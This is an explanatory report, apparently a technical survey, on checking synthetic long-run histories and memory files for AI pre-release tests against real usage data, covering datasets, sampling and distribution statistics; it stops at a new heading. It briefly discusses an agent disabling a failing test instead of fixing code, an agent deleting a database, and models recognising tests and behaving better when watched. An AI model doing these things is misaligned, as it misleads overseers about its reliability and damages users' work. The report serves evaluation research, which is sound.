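# Checking synthetic long-run histories and memory stores against real AI usage

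## What is being compared, and why does it matter whether it matches?

A synthetic history is an invented record of past use, written by people or a language model, that a tester gives to an AI system as if it were real. It may be a long conversation, the work log of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line), a file of stored memories, or all of these together. Most tests start with no history, so testers write synthetic ones to learn how a system behaves after weeks of use. Whether the results apply to real users depends on how closely the synthetic histories resemble real ones. Testers can check this statistically, much as a pollster checks a sample of respondents against the census.

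### What six weeks of use leave behind

An agent's long-run state consists of its context, its memory store and its environment. For example, a developer might have worked with a coding agent on an online shop's software for six weeks. The context is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Here it holds this morning's session, now 140 messages long, in which she asked for a change to the checkout page, rejected the first attempt, and then moved on to a slow database query. The memory store is a file on disk with notes from earlier sessions about the project's package manager, the tests' need for a local database, and her dislike of long comments. The environment is the repository, with a half-finished migration, two uncommitted files and a test that somebody switched off in week three.

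*From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) similarly divides a small coding agent into model context, persistent state and tool environment. The program around the model updates the persistent state and the tool environment independently. If a tool edits a file and the program then fails to save its record of the request, the edit can stay in place with nothing in the history to explain it. A person writing a synthetic history may well not think to include such a mismatch between the files and the history.

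The details of the memory store matter too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how the coding agent Claude Code loads its memory. Each session starts with a fresh context, into which the program loads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that the user writes, and the beginning of MEMORY.md, where the agent keeps its own notes. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. The agent opens more detailed notes only when it needs them. When a conversation gets long, compaction replaces older material with a summary. The program then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be lost. So a tester who writes a 400-line MEMORY.md and pastes all of it into the context creates a starting point that this agent would not normally have.

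Other products handle memory differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Hermes limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, that Gemini CLI places proposed memories in an inbox for the user to review, and that mini-SWE-agent deliberately keeps no separate memory. A memory store can therefore be realistic only for a given product.

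In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of systems with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that a test that resets the agent after each task makes the past irrelevant. Without the reset, a coding assistant may carry a repository's conventions from week to week, which is useful. It may also follow a months-old summary instead of newer evidence, because the summary ranks higher when the assistant searches its memory.

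### Why testers write the past themselves

The direct way to get a six-week state is to use the system for six weeks. A developer about to release a model rarely has that long, and the result would be one state from one person and one project.

Simulating the user saves calendar time but still costs money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. That is a little under two dollars a run, for benchmark tasks rather than weeks of work. Long histories cost disproportionately more because the model rereads the accumulated text at each turn. If every turn adds *k* tokens (roughly, word fragments) and nothing trims the context, the model reads about *kN*²/2 tokens over *N* turns. A thousand turns of 500 tokens make a history of half a million tokens, but the model reads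 about 250 million tokens in total. Caching and compaction reduce the cost of rereading but don't eliminate it, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) also singles it out. Someone then has to check the runs, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) describes both collection and validation as increasingly slow and expensive as tasks get longer and more realistic.

Replaying real logs avoids the wait, but the environment the agent worked in can be hard to recreate. An agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes exact reconstruction of that outside state as practically infeasible in some cases. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

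Hence the written past. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, a memory benchmark from the company Mem0, which makes a memory system, give a fairly full recipe:

1. A language model drafts a persona, for example an infrastructure engineer, with colleagues and tools.
2. The builders outline several years of that person's life, and the model expands the outline into quarterly plans with dated events, then into weekly events and conversations.
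3. Before anyone writes a message, the program carries out the planned actions in simulated apps such as a calendar, so that the messages can refer to records that exist.
4. A model writes the user's messages, until the history holds about 500,000 tokens of them.

The agent under test writes its own replies as it works through the history. Other testers write both sides of the conversation, which is cheaper, but then the history contains replies the agent never gave. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses a third arrangement in which an auditor model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try something else.

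Rathi and his co-authors concede that their histories may lack the variety of styles, languages and habits found in real conversations. The same caveat applies to almost every synthetic history.

### How a mismatch misleads

A model's next action depends on its context and on what its tools return. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things in an agent's past that can make later work harder: the transcript, tool outputs, the state of the environment and earlier errors. If the mix of these in a synthetic past doesn't match real usage, the test measures the model in the wrong situations.

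A little notation shows when this matters. Let *p*(*h*) be the share of real use with history *h*, let *q*(*h*) be the share of that history in the synthetic set, and let *b*(*h*) be the probability that the model shows some behaviour after *h*. Then

deployment rate = Σ *p*(*h*) *b*(*h*)

test rate = Σ *q*(*h*) *b*(*h*)

and the error is Σ (*q*(*h*) − *p*(*h*)) *b*(*h*). If the behaviour is equally likely after every history, the error is zero, however odd the synthetic set looks. The error grows when the set has too many or too few of the histories that make the behaviour likely.

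Suppose an agent switches off a failing test instead of fixing the code after 1% of calm histories and after 10% of histories in which the user has corrected it many times (all figures here are invented). If 30% of real histories contain many corrections, the deployment rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. If the writers of the synthetic set imagined a patient user, and only 5% of their histories contain many corrections, the estimated rate is 1.45%. That estimate is too low by a factor of about two and a half, even though the model is the same and every individual history may be believable.

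The calculation assumes that *b*(*h*) is the same in a test as in deployment, but a model that recognises an artificial past as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger note in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026) that invented system prompts, tools and codebases often contain clues that a capable model can pick up. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that models sometimes distinguish inserted replies from their own, so these replies can be clues too. Even a detail with no bearing on the task, such as an implausible file name, can therefore affect how the model behaves.

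The concern extends beyond long histories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general gap between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real-world use.

### Distributions, samples and features

The deployment distribution is the full range of histories that occur in real use, each with its frequency. Nobody observes all of it, so a tester can have only a reference sample, which is a limited number of real histories drawn from that distribution.

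How the tester samples conversations affects the result. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. A conversation with 100 user messages is therefore fifty times as likely to be picked on any given draw as a conversation with two. Picking conversations at random from the same logs would give a sample with far fewer long ones. Either method is acceptable, but the tester has to use the same sampling unit for the real and synthetic data. Williams and colleagues also state that their estimates hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled.

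No two long histories are alike, so testers compare their features rather than their exact words. A feature is a quantity that a program, a person or a model can measure in any history, such as the number of turns, the share of turns in which the user corrects the agent, or the number of entries in the memory store. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for judging simulated users of chatbots, annotates each dialogue on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, linguistics, identity, knowledge and error. It then compares the whole set of simulated dialogues with the whole set of real ones. Comparing whole sets is the right approach because every history in a set can be believable while the set misrepresents real use, as would happen with five hundred copies of one genuine conversation.

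A two-sample comparison tests whether two sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. To compare the number of turns in 500 real and 500 synthetic histories, the tester computes the average for each set and notes the difference. Even two random samples of real histories would differ somewhat, so the tester needs to estimate how much difference chance alone would produce. To do this, the tester pools all 1,000 histories, splits them at random into two groups of 500, and computes the difference again, repeating the process several thousand times. If the original difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation, and the two sets probably differ in number of turns. This is a permutation test, one of several kinds of two-sample test. It covers only the feature the tester chose, so two sets with the same average number of turns could still differ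 in every other feature.

### Five hundred against five hundred

The rest of this report uses one example. A tester has 500 synthetic and 500 real histories of the same coding agent, each with a memory file. The tester starts a new model from the end of each synthetic history, gives it the next request, and records what it does. The tester wants to know whether the results will hold for the real histories.

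Running the model on the real histories is usually better when it is possible. But the repositories and services behind a real history may have changed or gone, and users may have consented only to statistics on their logs. Five hundred histories is also a small sample for studying rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs after one history in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that it appears in none of the 500. The tester can write more synthetic histories and steer them towards suspicious situations. The real histories then serve as the reference sample, and for that purpose they have to be readable but not runnable.

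Each memory file also belongs to a particular history. In real use, the agent or its user writes the notes in response to events. A synthetic set could match the real one on conversations and memory files separately, even if the notes in each file have little to do with the conversation they are paired with.

### Three goals, three degrees of match

How close the match must be depends on what the tester wants to learn. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates two purposes that pre-release tests tend to mix: stressing a model in rare situations, and learning what it does in ordinary use and how often. Choosing between two models is a third purpose with its own requirements.

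**Estimating how often a behaviour occurs in deployment** requires the closest match. The synthetic set must contain the histories that affect the behaviour in the right proportions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists representative inputs among the conditions for any inference from a test to deployment, along with a large enough sample and results that generalise beyond the particular test items.

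Wrong proportions can sometimes be corrected by reweighting the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in real conversations, since the same failure rate produces more failures in a common category than in a rare one. In the invented example, a tester who knew that 30% of real histories contain many corrections could weight the 10% rate for those histories and the 1% rate for the rest by their real shares, and recover the overall rate of 3.7% from the badly proportioned set. This works only if synthetic histories with many corrections resemble real ones in every other respect that affects the behaviour, which is a strong assumption. Reweighting also cannot make up for a kind of history that the synthetic set lacks altogether.

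**Finding out whether a behaviour can occur** needs much less. One reproduced failure is enough, and the history that led to it need not be typical. A tester may write a session of 3,000 turns with a memory file full of contradictions and a user who rejects everything. Hardly anyone will produce that history, but if the agent then deletes a database, the tester has learned that it can. Making such a history look average would defeat its purpose. Anthropic similarly says of realism checks in Petri that some cues, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, come from the scenario itself, and that testers cannot or should not remove all of them.

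Kaur's argument also explains why a reproduced failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the behaviour is rare. If a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure is 1/ε times as probable from a model capable of the behaviour as from one that is not, or 100 times as probable if ε is 1%. A clean result is about equally probable from either model, because a capable model would probably pass too. An extreme history can therefore show that a failure is possible, but the failure rate across a set of extreme histories does not estimate any rate in deployment. A finding about the product still requires some realism, because a history that the agent's own software could never produce reveals something about the model but perhaps nothing about the risk to its users.

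**Comparing two models** falls somewhere between. Both models start from the same histories, so an error that shifts both rates equally cancels out, and the tester may need only the order. The trouble comes when the models react differently to the feature that is out of proportion. Add a second model to the invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after calm histories | 1% | 2% |
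| Failure rate after histories with many corrections | 10% | 4% |
| Overall, synthetic set (5% with many corrections) | 1.45% | 2.1% |
| Overall, real use (30% with many corrections) | 3.7% | 2.6% |

Model A can beat Model B on a synthetic test and still do worse in deployment. This can happen if one model is better at recognising tests, or if the assistant replies in the synthetic history were written by a model related to only one of the two, so that one continues in a familiar style and the other in an unfamiliar one. A synthetic set can be wrong about many things and still rank the two models correctly if it matches real usage on the features to which they respond differently, but testers seldom know in advance which features those are.

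## Which real usage data can serve as the reference?

A set of real histories needs two things to serve as a reference for long-run states: the text of the sessions and a way to link each person's sessions over weeks or months. The companies that run AI systems can have both, but outsiders often get only one. Every source also leaves out some kinds of use.

### Developers' own logs

Even researchers inside a company may work with only a filtered part of its logs. For their study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues drew about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which don't appear in the user's history), employees' conversations, and data from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. They also excluded conversations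 with attached files, because their software could not yet process them.

These exclusions remove much of the work use, probably including many of the longest histories. The tester with 500 coding-agent histories could not use the sample. Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on roughly 120,000 Codex runs, but these came from OpenAI employees and were limited to cases where the researchers had the full state of the code. People who build AI models may well use a coding agent differently from its customers.

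The ChatGPT sample also doesn't link one person's conversations, because OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis. A developer can keep that link. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024, using anonymous identifiers derived from logins and cookies. They skipped anyone who had been active in the previous three months, so that most histories would start at the beginning. They also drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more, because most people use the product on only a few days and a plain random sample would have contained few long histories.

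They found that heavy users, from their first conversations, wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than light users, and that individuals changed little afterwards. Differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within a person. A tester therefore can't create a realistic six-week history by extending a casual user's first afternoon.

### Public chat logs

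For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to have their chats collected and shared. This produced about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each internet address with a hash, a code that is the same every time that address appears.

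Ai2, which publishes WildChat, warns that the site mostly attracted developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. The conversations are also short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that, of roughly 100,000 sampled conversations, about 67% had two user turns or fewer and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Only a small part of WildChat could serve as a reference for long histories, and that part is now two to three years old.

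A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later months from templated requests, such as translation jobs that appear to come from a program, and used only the data from before September 2024. They also compared WildChat's mix of tasks with that of Bing Copilot users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.34 for light Copilot users and 0.26 for heavy ones, so WildChat is closer to the heavy users. That lean is a defect for most purposes but less of one here, because heavy users build up long histories.

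Individual users are hard to follow over time because one person's IP address changes with the device or network, and several people can share an address. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.6 million apparent users in WildChat-4.8M, of whom nearly 95% had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

The *sharetrawl* collection has more recent chats. It contains 244,484 conversations that people published through share links, including more than 100,000 from 2026, and is updated weekly. However, it has no field that identifies the user, and its maintainers note that people share what is interesting, impressive, funny or outrageous. People are therefore unlikely to share routine conversations from the fourth week of a database project.

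### Coding-agent sessions

Coding agents leave better public traces than chatbots because some developers store the logs next to their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install the logging tool Entire and push its records to public repositories. It excludes apparent bots and repositories whose licences forbid redistribution, and removes personal details and passwords. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. The September release has almost 18,000, about 16% of them from Entire's own repository.

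The most serious gap is that failed sessions may be missing. The tool saves a session when the developer commits code, so a session may never reach the dataset if the developer abandons the work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average success rating would be 58.6 out of 100 instead of the observed 73.2. The missing sessions probably contain many corrections and rejections, so a synthetic set that matched SWE-chat perfectly could still have too few of the histories after which an agent is most likely to misbehave.

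A second source is the chat histories that a tool called SpecStory exports as text files. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for these files and found 14,789 sessions in 1,441 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. The exports don't record which model ran, and they can contain copies. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an earlier analysis of SpecStory files, traced most copies to developers who had saved backups of their histories. In one case, removing the copies reduced 2,474 sessions to 444. A permutation test treats each history as a separate draw, so undetected copies make a reference sample look larger and more informative than it is.

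In both sources, the repository is the practical way to link sessions. Two-thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* had a single contributor, and the sequence of sessions in each of these comes close to one person's history with the agent on one project. In a shared repository, the sequence mixes several people's sessions, but it may still be the right reference for studying the state of the agent's files.

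*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is newer and is the largest public set, with 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents in 40,565 public repositories, from May 2025 to September 2026. GitHub shows these logs to anyone, so the researchers needed no opt-in, and the set includes failed sessions. Each session includes its prompts, tool calls and results, and the GitHub account involved, so a tester can follow an account for over a year. But nearly all the sessions come from a single agent, GitHub's Copilot, working in repositories with at least ten stars, and private and local work is absent. Each session also starts in a fresh sandbox, so less carries over between sessions than on a developer's own machine, and the records often lack the project's instruction file.

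In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, covering roughly eight months of ordinary use of Claude Code and Codex. A stable pseudonym links each person's sessions, but the release omits all messages and tool text, keeping only their lengths, times and token counts. A tester can use it to compare session lengths and pauses, but not topic drift or contradictions.

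### Exports that users donate

ChatGPT users can download their whole history and give it to researchers. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and had them request their data under European privacy law. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They had been active for 714 days on average, so this is one of the few sources with histories long enough for long-run tests. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, discussed in the section on memory stores, uses the same exports.

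Other donation drives reach different people. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses exports from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and excludes anyone with ten messages or fewer. Not everyone who qualifies takes part; in the donation study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed the study and handed over their history.

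Donors also differ from the people who decline. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of the companion service Character.AI who donated their chat logs with users who answered the same survey but didn't donate. Donors had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves, but they interacted less intensively and reported lower well-being. Because the study had survey answers from both groups, it could correct for these differences at least roughly, but a tester who has only the donated logs can't.

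Access is also a problem, because Karnam and colleagues share their data with nobody and will delete it within three years of the project's end. A tester would have to repeat the data collection, which may be feasible. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, or $3,500 for 500 people before the site's fees. Zhu and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session on the user's machine by default. A tester could therefore ask developers to donate those logs together with their memory files, which would provide the paired histories and memories that the chat datasets lack.

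| Source | Period | Can a tester link one person's sessions? | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, ChatGPT logs | Aug 2025 – Mar 2026 | No | Aggregate rates |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Bing Copilot logs | Jan – Sep 2024 | Yes, inside Microsoft | Aggregates over more than 200 users |
| Zhao and colleagues, WildChat | Apr 2023 – May 2024 | Unreliably, by hashed address | Full text |
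| Baumann and colleagues, SWE-chat | Jan – Sep 2026 | Through the repository | Full text, after accepting terms |
| Tang and colleagues, SpecStory files | Sep 2024 – Apr 2026 | Through the repository | Full text |
| Richards and colleagues, AgentLogs | May 2025 – Sep 2026 | Yes, by GitHub account | Full text |
| Zhu and colleagues, TraceLab | Sep 2025 – Jun 2026 | Yes, by pseudonym | Counts and times only |
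| Karnam and colleagues, donated exports | Dec 2022 – Jan 2026 | Yes | Published statistics |

AgentLogs and SWE-chat are the best public starting points for a coding agent, and each covers some of what the other lacks. AgentLogs includes failed sessions, while SWE-chat covers agents that run on the developer's own machine. Neither reliably captures notes that an agent keeps outside the repository.

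### Real use keeps changing

Between April and September 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Bing Copilot, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced such shifts mainly to new users with different habits, since existing users' habits hardly changed. New models can also change how people behave. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the share of conversations in which the person followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and Karnam and colleagues place most of the rise after the release of GPT-4o.

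A public dataset's statistics can also change because of how the data was collected. Between SWE-chat's first and second releases, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59%. Agents may have improved, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) used a 19 August snapshot with 5,851 sessions, a third as many as the September release, so a claim that synthetic data matches SWE-chat is hard to interpret without the snapshot date. In AgentLogs, requests for code review make up almost two-thirds of the sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025 and are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. If so, synthetic data matched to those two weeks would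 reproduce a temporary change in logging.

Williams and colleagues measured how much such movement affects behaviour. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared the week-to-week variation in its rate during one model's deployment with the change in its rate from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) during deployments. The researchers had sampled from long windows for coverage, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

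That is a reason to use a short, recent window, but a six-week history does not fit into two weeks. Williams and colleagues date a conversation by its last user message. A tester could date histories the same way and include every one whose latest session falls within the past two weeks, no matter when it began.

The older sessions will then contain replies from older models. A test of release day needs such sessions, because a new model inherits its predecessor's notes and half-finished work. Logs from before the release don't contain the histories that will exist six weeks later, when the new model will have written most of the recent history itself, some users will be new, and existing users may have changed their habits in response to it.

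A tester can at least check whether the choice of window matters by weighting the model's results first to last month's usage and then to usage from six months earlier. If both weightings lead to the same decision, another shift of that size probably won't change it. If the decisions differ, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single rate. It would also be a mistake to tune the synthetic set to match last month's usage more closely than the previous month's usage does.

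### Comparing without the private logs

An outsider can start with published statistics. Richards and colleagues describe a Microsoft study that covered 13.5 million GitHub Copilot conversations, far more than any public dataset, but released only aggregates. Averages and percentages usually describe one feature at a time, so they don't show how features occur together. Suppose a developer reports that 30% of its histories contain many corrections and 20% exceed 100 turns (invented figures). A synthetic set could match both percentages but put all the corrections in short histories, even if most of the real ones were in long histories. Some aggregates also leave out absolute values. For example, Hicke and Tomlinson report Bing Copilot's messages per conversation only relative to the first day of the sample.

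Differing definitions also make datasets hard to compare. Baumann and colleagues compared SWE-chat with Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code. Turn durations broadly agreed, but the agent stopped to ask a question much less often in SWE-chat. Outsiders can't recount Anthropic's sessions to check whether this gap comes from different users or different counting methods.

The developer can also run the comparison itself. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of the company's models write new final replies to WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic. They published only the rates, which agreed fairly well for ordinary chat but much less well for the categories closest to agentic work. Because this kind of check compares behaviour, the rates can agree even if the histories differ, as long as the differences don't affect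 the tested behaviours in the tested models.

The same arrangement would work for features such as the number of corrections or topic changes. A tester could send a developer the program that counts them, and the developer could run it on private logs and return a distribution or a test result, so no conversation would leave the company. But the tester would have to trust the developer's choice of logs and could not look at individual histories to find out why a comparison failed.

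A public dataset can act as a go-between. For any feature expressed as a share of histories,

|synthetic − private| ≤ |synthetic − public| + |public − private|

A tester can compute the first term on the right, and a developer can publish the second once for everybody. If the share of histories with many corrections differs by 5 percentage points between the synthetic and public sets, and by 12 between the public set and the private logs, the synthetic set is at most 17 points off from the private logs. Hicke and Tomlinson have done something close to the developer's part for chat. They measured the gap between WildChat and Bing Copilot, and released their classification code so that others can label conversations the same way. The bound is a worst case, holds only for the feature and period that the developer measured, and is too loose to be useful when the public set differs greatly from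 private use.

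## How are length and topic drift compared?

Testers often begin with length because a program can measure it without interpreting the text. But every history has several lengths, and a synthetic set can match real usage on one and differ greatly on the others.

### Five ways to measure length

A turn is one user message and everything the agent does until it stops. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running the tests. Tokens measure the amount of text. A session is one continuous interaction that begins with a fresh context. Elapsed time runs from the first event to the last, including the nights in between.

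Researchers don't use the word "turn" consistently. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ISE*, describe a method for generating agent training data. Their histories average 8.12 user turns but 68.24 "total dialogue turns", because the second count includes every reply and tool result. When they recounted another dataset the same way, its average rose from the published 12 turns to 18.5.

Software inserts some "user" turns. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 252,557 sessions of Claude Code and of OpenClaw, an agent for errands such as scheduling and messages. Users wrote only 30.8% of OpenClaw's input turns, and the software around the model inserted the rest.

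Token counts are an equally unreliable measure of length. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the models read 54.9 billion input tokens, all but 2.3 billion of which were already in the provider's cache. Compaction can also leave a session with a long history but a short context, and it happened at least once in 9.7% of their sessions.

These measures can rank products in opposite orders. OpenClaw sessions average more input turns than Claude Code sessions (10.7 against 7.8) but fewer tool calls (22.2 against 52.4). How turns are divided into sessions also affects the agent's state. A single 500-turn session will probably trigger compaction, while fifty ten-turn sessions each start fresh, connected only by the memory store and the files. A tester worried about crowded contexts should therefore match tokens first, and one worried about old notes should match sessions and elapsed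 time.

Published tests are hard to compare for the same reason. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks with lengths of 10–20 tasks, 24–30 rounds, hundreds of turns, and 50–500 sessions. Its own benchmark gives every user 25 sessions, which makes scoring easier, but the number of sessions varies among real users.

### Why averages are not enough

Zhu and colleagues report these figures per session for Claude Code and Codex together:

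| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | 9.2 | 1 | 18 | 137 |
| Tool calls | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Elapsed time | 8.2 hours | 5.1 minutes | 5.9 hours | 206.5 hours |

The median session among Zhu and colleagues' developers has one request, and a few very long sessions pull the mean up to 9.2. Luo and colleagues' generated histories have nearly the same mean, 8.12 user turns, but their median is 8 and the longest has 23. Luo and colleagues built these histories to train agents on operating-system tasks and had no reason to imitate Zhu and colleagues' developers, but a tester who compared only the means would conclude that the two sets were similar.

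A quantile comparison avoids this mistake. The tester sorts each set by length and compares the lengths at the same percentiles, such as the 50th (the median), 90th and 99th. This is easy to read and shows where the sets differ, but it gives several numbers rather than one.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic reduces the comparison to one number. For every length *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of histories with length *x* or less. Plotted against *x*, this gives a cumulative curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

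*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_synthetic(*x*) − *F*_real(*x*)|

At five turns, Zhu and colleagues' curve is at least 50%. Luo and colleagues' curve is at most 8.9%, because 91.1% of their histories have 6 to 10 user turns. So *D* is at least 0.41, even though the means differ by only about one turn.

The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the two curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*_synthetic(*x*) − *F*_real(*x*)| d*x*

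With two sets of 500 histories, the tester can compute the distance by sorting each set by length, pairing the shortest with the shortest and so on up to the longest, and averaging the 500 differences. The result is in the same unit as the feature, so a distance of 45 turns means that paired histories differ by 45 turns on average.

These two statistics can disagree sharply. Suppose 90% of real sessions have 10 turns and 10% have 500 (invented figures), and compare three synthetic sets with them:

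| Set | Mean | Median | *D* | *W* (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: 90% have 10 turns, 10% have 500 | 59 | 10 | – | – |
| Every history has 59 turns | 59 | 59 | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| 90% have 10 turns, 10% have 50 | 14 | 10 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 90% have 12 turns, 10% have 500 | 60.8 | 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The first synthetic set has exactly the right mean, but none of its histories is realistic. The second has no long sessions, a serious fault in a test of long-run behaviour, but *D* is only 0.1 because the fault affects a tenth of the histories. The third is nearly perfect, yet *D* is 0.9 because the two extra turns move most of the histories past the point where the real curve jumps.

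*D* depends on how many histories are out of place, and *W* also depends on how far out of place they are. *W* is usually more useful for long-run histories, although a few enormous sessions can dominate it. Taking logarithms of the lengths first reduces this problem, since the step from 10 turns to 20 then counts as much as the step from 500 to 1,000. The upper quantiles are worth printing beside either statistic. With 500 histories on each side, chance alone pushes *D* above roughly 0.086 about one time in twenty, so a synthetic set that lacked the longest 5% of histories could easily pass.

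### The longest turns in Claude Code

The tail of a usage distribution can change a lot while the median barely moves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If those rare turns had each grown by 20 minutes and the rest had stayed the same, the mean would have risen by only 1.2 seconds.

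The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Later data come from smaller groups. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found a median Claude Code turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Zhu and colleagues' sessions, which run to June 2026 and include Codex, have a median response time of 38 seconds and a 99th percentile of 44 minutes. Turns of about 45 minutes were therefore roughly ten times as common in Zhu and colleagues' sessions as among Claude Code users generally in early 2026. A tester's synthetic set would differ noticeably depending on which of these sources they used for the longest turns.

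Duration is also hard to match in a written history, because nothing actually ran. A 45-minute turn appears only as timestamps and a long series of tool calls, and a faster model might do the same work in 20 minutes. Tool calls per turn are easier to reproduce. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. Typical novice sessions had about five actions per prompt and expert ones had 12, so a synthetic set with ten actions after every prompt would match the overall average but fit neither group.

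Five hundred sessions of four turns each contain 2,000 turns, of which only about two are longer than the 99.9th percentile. That is too few to check the extreme tail, so a tester with a sample of that size would do better to compare quantiles up to about the 99th percentile and treat longer turns as stress tests.

### A random session or a random moment

The target can change greatly depending on whether testers sample sessions or turns. In the invented example above, the real sessions average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 59 turns, and the long sessions contribute 50 of those 59. A randomly chosen session is therefore long 10% of the time, but a randomly chosen turn comes from a long session about 85% of the time.

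To measure what share of sessions ever contain a deleted file, a comparison should count each session once. It should count each turn once if the question is how likely the agent is to do something harmful at its next step, because most steps happen in long sessions. Statisticians call the second approach length-weighted sampling, and it can happen unnoticed. Anthropic sampled traffic from other companies' software by picking individual tool calls, and warns that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row.

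The tester with 500 synthetic histories starts the new model from the end of each one, but a turn picked at random from real usage usually falls somewhere in the middle of its session. In the example, such a turn has about 212 earlier turns on average. Finished sessions average only 59 turns, so synthetic histories matched to their lengths would be much too short for estimating a rate per turn. The simplest remedy is to cut each real session at a random turn, weight it by its number of turns before the cut, and compare the synthetic histories with these shortened sessions. The 50 long sessions among the 500 real ones then carry 85% of the weight, so the comparison depends largely on them.

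"Moment" should also mean a turn here, rather than a minute. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the agent spent 92.3% of elapsed session time waiting for the user, so a minute picked at random would usually fall in a session left open overnight.

### Sessions that hadn't finished

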